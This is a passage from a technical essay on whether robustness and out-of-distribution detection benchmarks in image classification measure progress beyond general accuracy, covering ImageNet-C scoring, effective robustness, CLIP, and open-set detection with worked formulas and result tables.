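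The choice of metric also changes how closely R-Judge appears to follow capability. For the same twenty models and verdicts, the correlation with MMLU is 76% for F1, 40% for recall and 16% for the share of harmless records judged safe. One could therefore call R-Judge a capability test or a distinct safety test, depending on the metric.

Results on other benchmarks also depend on the scoring method, as they do on R-Judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) took five popular benchmarks of harmful behaviour and combined each one's prompts with each one's scoring method, making 25 versions. Across 13 open models, the scoring methods caused more variation in results than the prompts did. The choice of benchmark most affected the rankings of middling models and of models adapted to specialist fields.

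## Accuracy on shifted images and the accuracy trend

A classifier with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually also does better on images with fog, cartoons and newly collected photographs. A gain on one of these tests is more than a capability gain only if it exceeds what the rise in ordinary accuracy would predict. Computer-vision researchers were already adjusting for ordinary accuracy in 2019, three years before Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to do so. The results depend heavily on how researchers make this adjustment.

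### Two scores for corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ImageNet-C two scores. Both use AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, as a yardstick, because some corruptions hide an object more than others do. Let E(s,c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) ÷ Σ E_AlexNet(s,c),

where the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A classifier that makes as many mistakes as AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

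The relative corruption error first subtracts the error rate on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] ÷ Σ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

It measures how much worse a classifier gets when the images get worse. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images and, averaged over the severities, 81.9% of foggy ones, a rise of 38.4 points. Here are two invented classifiers on the same test:

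| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error in fog | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 62% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| Q | 20% | 55% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

Q makes fewer mistakes than P in fog, so its corruption error is lower. But fog raises Q's error rate by 35 points and P's by only 22, so P has the better relative score.

Real networks showed the same disagreement:

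| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative score got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better designs had barely changed corruption robustness in itself. In the last two rows, however, ResNeXt-101 did better on both scores than ResNeXt-50, a smaller version of the same network, so greater size seemed to bring some robustness beyond the gain in accuracy. Changing the network could also help as much as a special training method. Training ResNet-50 on restyled images as well as ordinary ones lowered the mCE to 69.3%, and replacing it with ResNeXt-50 lowered the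 mCE to 68.2%.

Readers need both scores because the relative score is also flawed. It favours classifiers that have little accuracy to lose. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative corruption error is zero.

Later papers often gave only the first score, the mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) summarises ImageNet-C results by the average error and the mCE, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) calls the mCE the benchmark's "established performance metric". Ren and colleagues complained about this trend, but not every paper followed it. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) reports both scores, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists both as basic metrics. When a paper gives only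 the mCE, a new robustness method and a better network can look the same.

### Effective robustness

Subtracting the clean error rate assumes that every classifier should lose the same number of points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead measured how much classifiers of a given accuracy usually lose. They tested 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, and fitted a trend that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from ordinary accuracy x:

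logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is useful here because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentage points could predict impossible values. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(ordinary accuracy).

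This is the 2022 idea of an excess over the capability trend, with a curve in place of a straight line.

Taori and colleagues give an example of two classifiers. One scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. If we assume that the shift usually reduces the odds of a correct answer by 40% (w = 1 and b = ln 0.6), the first classifier's odds should fall from 4:1 to 2.4:1, an accuracy of 70.6%. Its actual score on shifted images is 4.4 points higher than that. The second classifier's odds should fall from 9:1 to 5.4:1, an accuracy of 84.4%. Its actual score is 8.4 points lower than that, even though it is more accurate than the first classifier on shifted images.

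A model can also rise above the trend by getting worse at its ordinary task, so Taori and colleagues separately report how much the method changes a given model's accuracy on shifted images. They call this change relative robustness, a confusing name because it is unrelated to relative corruption error. A useful method should improve both relative robustness and the model's position relative to the trend.

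### Which methods rose above the line

The study covered 204 models in 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or altered training images, and 30 were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. The conditions included seven natural shifts, meaning sets of unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds.

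Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on most of these sets very well. For standard models, it explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and about 95% on ObjectNet. Every model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both. Hardly any of the robustness methods made the gap smaller than the trend predicted.

Training on more data sometimes helped. A network trained on 11,000 classes of ImageNet pictures had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Another network, trained using 300 million images from Google, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the usual 8.6. But a different network trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23, so more data was not enough by itself. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet,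 down to one thirty-second of the pictures, the models became less accurate but stayed on the trend line. The researchers concluded that training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and that its effects were small and inconsistent.

Results for adversarial training were more mixed. On one set of videos, the researchers scored each model on the frame it handled worst among near-identical neighbours. Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the accuracy trend on average, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on those worst frames than the ordinary version. Their accuracy fell less from easy to difficult frames largely because it was lower on the easy frames.

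Gains on artificially corrupted images seldom carried over to natural photographs. Several methods beat the accuracy trend on corrupted images, but across the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 24% with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For small optimised perturbations, the correlation was −5%. A team could therefore make differential progress on ImageNet-C without making a classifier any more reliable on newly collected pictures. That progress could still be useful, since some real photographs are taken in conditions such as fog.

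Robustness methods did better on ImageNet-R. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images. Combining it with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and also raised accuracy on the renditions by 5.7 points. Models trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points. These results support Ren and colleagues' judgement that *The Many Faces of Robustness* made differential progress, at least on renditions.

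ImageNet-A scores have a 97.9% rank correlation with ordinary accuracy, but the trend line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. For more accurate models, each further point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### Explanations of the trend

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to test how widely such trends hold. The models included old methods such as random forests and nearest-neighbour search, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training data. On CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it, 1,060 models fell almost exactly on one line, and ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new version. Changing a model's size, training length or number of training pictures moved it along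 the line but not off it. The trend also held for satellite images from later years, where ordinary accuracy explained 98% of the variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of why this happens. Picture two classes of image as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. A distribution shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random push runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so it hardly changes which side a point falls on. What remains affects every classifier in the same way:

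Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a cloud to the boundary. If α ÷ γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, regardless of how they were trained.

The crucial assumption is that the shift does not depend on the classifier. An attacker who chooses the shift's direction for a particular classifier breaks the trend. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can also break it, and may lift a model above the trend line.

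Another explanation is that classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. The weaker model was right where the stronger one was wrong on less than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. They proved that if such cases are rare and the shift is not too large, the models' accuracies must lie close to a line.

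Nesting alone does not guarantee a linear trend. Three perfectly nested classifiers might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, so images that only the weakest gets wrong make up 10% of the test. If a drastic shift raised that share to 40%, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which would not fall close to a line when plotted against the original accuracies.

On this account, a classifier will stay on the trend if a method only helps it solve the next-hardest pictures, in the order earlier classifiers solved them. To rise above the trend, it has to get different pictures right. That may be why so many robustness methods had so little effect under natural shifts.

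### CLIP and training on web data

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, a different kind of model, scored well above the line. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text to score how well a picture matches a sentence. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "an image of a lion" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the model does it without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

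*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, most earlier models lost about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6.

CLIP's robustness advantage shrank when a simple classifier was fitted to its internal features using ImageNet's training pictures. Ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had recently taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. A large gain in ordinary accuracy can therefore bring no gain in robustness if it comes from fitting one dataset more closely.

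*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five differences between CLIP and earlier models that might explain its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text in classification, and the training objective that matches pictures with captions. To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The captioned model followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The earlier experiments with random fractions of a dataset had already made size an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that almost all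 the robustness came from the variety of the images. Text helped indirectly, because captions let researchers train on a varied collection that nobody had labelled.

Other results suggest that this variety works because the training data already includes the shifts. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on differently filtered sets of images. The choice of set changed effective robustness on ImageNet-R and on a collection of sketches, but made almost no difference on natural photographs, which the filter left alone. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP did no better than standard models on ImageNet-C. On MNIST's handwritten digits, CLIP was only 88% accurate, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and its makers found almost no similar images in its training data. *From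 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that large pretrained models may look robust because their training covers many cases, and may still fail on other kinds of shift.

### One trend for different training sets

CLIP is hard to compare with ImageNet classifiers because ordinary accuracy is supposed to mean accuracy on data like the training data, and CLIP did not train on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models seemed more robust, but when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models did. Each group did worse on the other's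 ordinary test, which lowered its predicted score and made its actual score look high by comparison.

Their solution was to predict from both accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

They fitted this to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a large set of captioned web images) or on mixtures of the two. ImageNet accuracy alone explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. When both were used for the prediction, effective robustness averaged over four shifted sets fell from 6.0 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.6 to 0.8 for the YFCC models. Published LAION-trained CLIP models, which the team had not used to fit the trend, still beat the prediction on ImageNet-R by 7.5 points, down from 39.8.

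Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers, but CLIP still names more of the cartoon lighthouses correctly. LAION is a large sample of the web, so it probably contains many drawings. If so, accuracy on LAION already measures part of the skill that ImageNet-R tests, and controlling for it removes that part from the comparison. Shi and colleagues warn that the shifted sets may be more familiar to models trained on web data. Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which companies often keep private.

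In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used only ImageNet as the reference because no model stood out when they used YFCC. Measured against ImageNet, they found zero-shot CLIP models the most robust. Further training on ImageNet reduced this advantage but usually left a good part of it. Many of the robust models, but none of the non-robust ones, had a few internal signals far larger than the rest. Such signals could help diagnose robustness when the training data are secret.

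### Weak and reversed trends

The trend has exceptions. One in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, where classifiers are tested on detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of their training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

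Some artificial corruptions also break the pattern. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on foggy images, but only 44% when Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel independently. The figure rose to 93% when they used noise that was correlated across pixels in the same way as real images. This fits their mathematical model, in which the trend holds if the shift stretches the clouds of data points equally in every direction.

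Models sometimes follow more than one trend line. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained only on wildlife photographs. Pretraining made no such difference on satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps models handle changes of viewpoint, which is useful for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images, because those are all taken from directly above.

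The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Training for higher ordinary accuracy would then make models perform worse in use.

### Models in 2026

Researchers still use the ImageNet variants. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent vision models on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, and reports that two models trained on images paired with text, PE-Core and SigLIP2, have the best zero-shot averages. These averages combine accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, so it remains uncertain how far the newest models have closed the gap between the two.

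Results on VisRO, a newer test, are easier to interpret. VisRO has 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, counting points and folding shapes, each with an ordinary version and a shifted one. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot scores on it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Share of the odds that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 points | 33% |
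| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 points | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 points | 38% |

The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, shows that the shift cuts each model's odds of a correct answer to between a third and two-fifths of what they were on the ordinary puzzles. The three models could therefore lie on much the same trend, and the smaller gap in points for the more accurate models doesn't seem to be a sign of growing robustness. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though, and since none of them trained on the ordinary puzzles, the shifted ones may simply be harder.

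Model size predicts robustness poorly in at least one medical field. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tests models that analyze tissue slides, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. The correlation between size and robustness ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the dataset. The paper attributes the differences in robustness mainly to model design and the diversity of the training data, much as Fang and colleagues had for CLIP.

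### Robust compared with what?

CLIP makes it hard to separate robustness gains from capability gains. By the 2022 definition, training a general-purpose model on web images is capability work. Yet CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet was well above the ImageNet trend, which robustness methods had failed to achieve for years. Effective robustness is therefore different from differential safety progress. Researchers measure effective robustness by comparing a model with others trained on ImageNet, but judging differential safety progress requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Companies had good commercial reasons to train on web data whatever safety researchers did.

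This is more a practical difficulty for Hendrycks and Mazeika's test than an objection to it. Someone has to refit the trend when training practice changes. DeepAugment beat the ImageNet-R trend at the time, but a developer who now starts with a web-trained model needs to know whether DeepAugment improves that model, which the 2020 figure doesn't show.

The evidence supports Ren and colleagues' suspicion that rising scores on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet mostly reflect general capability. It supports the same conclusion less strongly for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, which they did not test, because some training methods raise scores there above the accuracy trend.

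More accurate models reliably do better on many shifts, which gives some support to those who count any reduction in mistakes as safety. But their argument depends on the trend holding where people use the system. A hospital choosing a tumour detector would have to test it on the hospital's own slides rather than rely on 95% accuracy at other hospitals.

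## Whether better classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better

A classifier can correctly label a cartoon lighthouse, but none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fits a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, so the classifier should flag that image as unfamiliar. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 plot suggested that better classifiers are also better at it, up to a ceiling. Ren and colleagues left OOD detection out of their safetywashing study. Other researchers have tested many more models, and the correlations they found between classification accuracy and OOD detection range from almost perfect to almost zero.

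### Closed-set accuracy and unseen classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) started from the worry that a strong classifier might be worse at spotting new classes because it had fitted the old ones too closely. They compared each classifier's closed-set accuracy with its open-set score. Closed-set accuracy is ordinary accuracy when every test picture belongs to a known class. The open-set score is the AUROC for telling known classes from classes the classifier never saw in training.

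The standard benchmarks for this task are small. For example, a network might learn six of the ten digits and then have to separate new pictures of those six from pictures of the other four. In the hardest, TinyImageNet, it learns 20 classes and must separate them from 180 others. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on these benchmarks by three methods and found a 95% correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

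That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it mixes datasets. Classifying images and spotting unfamiliar ones are both easy with digits and both hard with small photographs, so the correlation could be high even if improving a classifier on a single dataset did not improve detection.

Their ImageNet test avoids this problem, since every network was trained on the same 1,000 classes. The unseen classes came from a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 categories arranged in a tree. Vaze and colleagues picked 1,000 far from the training classes in the tree (the easy set) and 1,000 close to them (the hard set). Across several families of network, the correlation was 88% on the hard set and 63% on the easy one. Within the ResNet family, it was 99% or more on both.

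One network, a Vision Transformer (ViT), did not follow the trend. But it had trained on the larger ImageNet before its final training on the 1,000 classes, so it had already learned from pictures of the supposedly unseen categories. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect categories it had not seen.

### Two scores from the same classifier

Detection depends on how researchers turn a classifier's output into a measure of strangeness. The softmax turns a classifier's raw outputs z, called logits, into probabilities:

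p(k) = exp(z(k)) ÷ Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest probability. Vaze and colleagues proposed the largest logit instead. With either score, a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Here are invented logits for a classifier that knows only cats, dogs and trucks:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Truck | Largest probability | Largest logit |
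|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 9 | 6 | 5 | 93.6% | 9 |
| A cat that looks like a dog | 8 | 7.5 | 1 | 62.2% | 8 |
| An aeroplane | 0 | 1 | 4 | 93.6% | 4 |

The largest probability is the same for the aeroplane and the typical cat, and it is lowest for the dog-like cat, which therefore looks the strangest. The aeroplane and the typical cat tie because the softmax uses only the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from each of the typical cat's logits gives 4, 1 and 0, which are the aeroplane's logits in another order. The largest logit also depends on their overall level, so it correctly identifies the aeroplane as the strangest picture.

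In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Most were worse at detecting unseen classes with the largest logit than with the largest probability, but a few were much better. One large ViT improved by 10.6% and became the best detector in the study.

### Better training against specialised methods

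By 2021 researchers had developed many methods specifically for open-set recognition. ARPL+CS, one of the leading ones, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and also trains on generated images meant to be confusing. OpenHybrid, another leading method, adds a second model that estimates how typical an input is of the training data. Developers usually compared such methods with an ordinary classifier, using its largest class probability to judge whether an input was familiar.

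Vaze and colleagues gave the ordinary classifier better training of the kind that people use to raise accuracy. These are some of their steps on TinyImageNet:

| Training | Score used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | Largest probability | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| The same network | Largest logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning schedule | Largest logit | 77.7% | 74.8% |
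| The same, with more varied image distortions | Largest logit | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | Largest logit | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, with a gentler start and label smoothing | Largest logit | 84.2% | 83.0% |

AUROC rose by 14.1 points, with 13.4 from better training and 0.7 from changing the score. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 93% across the full series. This is better evidence than the 95% figure because the dataset and the network design stayed the same.

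The retrained classifier with the largest-logit score beat the best published results on four of the six standard benchmarks. It came close on the other two, scoring 99.3% against 99.7% for ARPL+CS on handwritten digits and 93.6% against 95.0% for OpenHybrid on CIFAR-10. When Vaze and colleagues gave ARPL+CS the improved training too, its average was within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's.

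Much of the earlier progress in open-set recognition had therefore depended on comparison with a weak baseline. The baseline figure most papers quoted for TinyImageNet, 57.7%, came from networks trained for only 30 passes over the training data. Papers on new methods often left out closed-set accuracy, so readers couldn't see how much of a gain came from a better classifier. Reporting the two measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for would have exposed this.

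Well-trained classifiers still made many errors at a larger scale. A ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy unseen classes and 72.8% on the hard ones, so it misranked more than a quarter of the pairs that matched an image from a known class with one from a hard unseen class. How closely the unseen classes resembled the known ones mattered far more than how many there were. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

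### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation partly through calibration. Their argument has four steps:

1. The usual training loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities are correct, so with unlimited data it would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier.
2. A classifier that makes fewer test errors is probably closer to that ideal.
3. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence on pictures that it is likely to get wrong.
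4. It will get every picture from a new class wrong, so it should have low confidence on those too.

The first step is a mathematical result, but the second is an assumption and the fourth doesn't follow from the others. Calibration concerns pictures from the known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99% sure that an aeroplane is a dog. Calibration also describes an average, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can give every picture the same score, which would make it useless as a detector.

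Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on a network's features, the list of numbers that represents each picture just before the logits. This list can be pictured as an arrow. Each logit is the product of the arrow's length, the length of a second arrow for the class, and the cosine of the angle between them. When Vaze and colleagues tracked a small network as it trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature arrows grew longer for those classes than for unseen ones. Longer arrows reduce the loss on pictures the network classifies correctly but increase it on pictures it misclassifies, so difficult pictures keep shorter arrows. If the network treats pictures from a new class like difficult pictures, their largest logits will be low. This fits the success of the largest-logit score, although they tracked training on only one small dataset.

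A third reason is that a network's largest-probability score is often similar for unfamiliar pictures and for familiar ones it mislabels, so a network that makes fewer mistakes will almost automatically do better at detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and separated the familiar pictures that each network labelled correctly from those it got wrong. With the largest-probability score, the average AUROC was 90.7% for the correctly labelled pictures and only 67.7% for the mislabelled ones.

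The AUROC over all familiar pictures is the average of those two figures, weighted by accuracy a:

AUROC = a × 90.7% + (1 − a) × 67.7%.

Increasing accuracy from 60% to 80% raises the AUROC from 81.5% to 86.1%, even if the network gets no better at separating unfamiliar pictures from those it classifies correctly or from those it misclassifies. Perfect accuracy would give 90.7%, close to the 88% ceiling that Hendrycks and Woodside extrapolated. The formula describes only part of the link between accuracy and detection, because both averages can change with training. That part also depends on the detector. GRAM, which detects unusual correlations among a network's internal signals, scored 89.7% on both groups, so correcting the network's mistakes would not raise its AUROC in this way.

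### Larger collections of classifiers

Galil and colleagues built a separate test for each of their 525 classifiers. They took thousands of classes from the larger ImageNet and grouped them into eleven levels of difficulty by how confidently the classifier mislabelled them. Some classes were hard for all the classifiers. For example, viceroy butterflies look so much like monarchs, an ImageNet class, that every classifier labelled more than half of them as monarchs.

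Accuracy predicted detection of unfamiliar inputs better than any other factor examined, with a rank correlation of 65%. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation was only 34–43%, though some drop is to be expected when accuracies are closer together. Within this group, how well a classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones had a correlation of 54–77% with detection, making it a better guide than accuracy for choosing among strong classifiers.

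Training methods also affected detection. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's probabilities, usually improved it. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet also helped, but Galil and colleagues drew their unfamiliar classes from that dataset, so this result has the same contamination problem as the one for Vaze and colleagues' ViT.

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that had the same design and training images and differed only in training recipe. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from objects similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits. Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to detect unfamiliar images better, with a rank correlation of 38%. The correlation was −8% among networks above that accuracy and 4% across all 56.

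These correlations are not directly comparable with Vaze and colleagues' figures because they pool all the detectors, and differences between detectors add noise. The low-accuracy group also consisted mostly of adversarially trained networks. Still, a recipe that raised accuracy above the original level clearly did not automatically improve detection.

Both studies can be right. Networks in the ResNet family differ mainly in size, and a larger network seems to improve both accuracy and detection. Krumpl and colleagues treat size as a confounding factor and remove it, which makes sense for studying training recipes. But size belongs in the comparison when the question is whether detection improves by default, because developers build larger networks anyway. They also adopt new recipes, some of which make detection worse.

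The match between training recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Only the kind of unfamiliar image accounted for more, at 34%. Several leading detectors, such as ReAct, which clips unusually strong internal signals, were at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test detectors. A new detector's gain on that network may therefore shrink or disappear on a network trained with a modern recipe.

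### Recipes that raise accuracy and harm detection

Mixup, the blending technique that Hendrycks and Woodside had named as harmful to detection, is a clear case. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% truck, the network has to answer with those proportions. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without it:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
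|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| AUROC, house numbers as unfamiliar | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Mixup made the network more accurate on ordinary pictures and much more accurate on corrupted ones, but considerably worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A developer who reported only the corruption benchmark could truthfully claim a robustness gain.

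Pinto and colleagues think mixup harms detection because the network almost never sees an unblended picture in training, so it learns to be somewhat unsure about everything and low confidence no longer indicates an unfamiliar input. *On Mixup Training* (2019) had concluded that mixup helps detection, because it lowered confidence on unseen classes and random noise. But lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs helps only if confidence on familiar ones stays high. RegMixup adds ordinary training on unblended pictures and uses more even blends. These changes restored detection and raised accuracy further, so the two are not inherently in conflict.

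Label smoothing is another common way to raise accuracy. Ordinary training asks the network to put 100% on the correct class. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the target for the correct class becomes

(1 − α) + α ÷ K,

and every other class gets α ÷ K. With 1,000 classes and α at 0.1, the correct class gets 90.01% and each of the others 0.01%.

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved accuracy and calibration but always made OOD detection worse, and that stronger smoothing worsened it more. The decline in detection despite better calibration counts against the calibration explanation.

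Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found similar damage in a related task, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. They showed from the training loss that smoothing lowers the largest logit, and lowers it more when the network is more likely to be right. Correct answers therefore lose more confidence than mistakes do, which makes them harder to tell apart. When only 1% of accepted ImageNet answers could be wrong, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every picture. Rescaling the logits after training repaired most of the damage. All these pictures belonged to known classes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

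Vaze and colleagues had used label smoothing in the last step of their TinyImageNet series, where AUROC rose by almost five points. They chose the smoothing strength that maximised accuracy, which was zero on the other five standard benchmarks. Their small network was trained on only 20 classes, and they scored inputs by its largest logit. Either difference may explain the disagreement. Their result at least shows that label smoothing doesn't always harm detection.

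### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, takes a more direct approach. The network trains on its usual pictures and also on a collection of unrelated ones, for which it has to spread its probability evenly over all classes. The loss is

ordinary loss on familiar pictures + α × loss against equal probabilities on the outliers,

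where α here sets the weight of the outliers.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared Outlier Exposure with other methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six sets of unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. With the largest class probability as the detection score, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%, while accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.2%. Because accuracy fell, better classification can't explain the gain in detection. By the 2022 standard, most of the gain looks like differential progress.

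The advantage did not survive at scale. Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-50 with two different collections of outliers and tested it on unseen ImageNet classes, bird species, cars and aircraft. With the largest-logit score, the average AUROCs were:

| Training | Average AUROC on unseen classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% |
| Outlier Exposure, photographs of places | 80.8% |
| Outlier Exposure, varied web photographs | 71.1% |

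The photographs of places helped a little on ImageNet itself, from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easy set and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the hard one. The losses came from birds, cars and aircraft.

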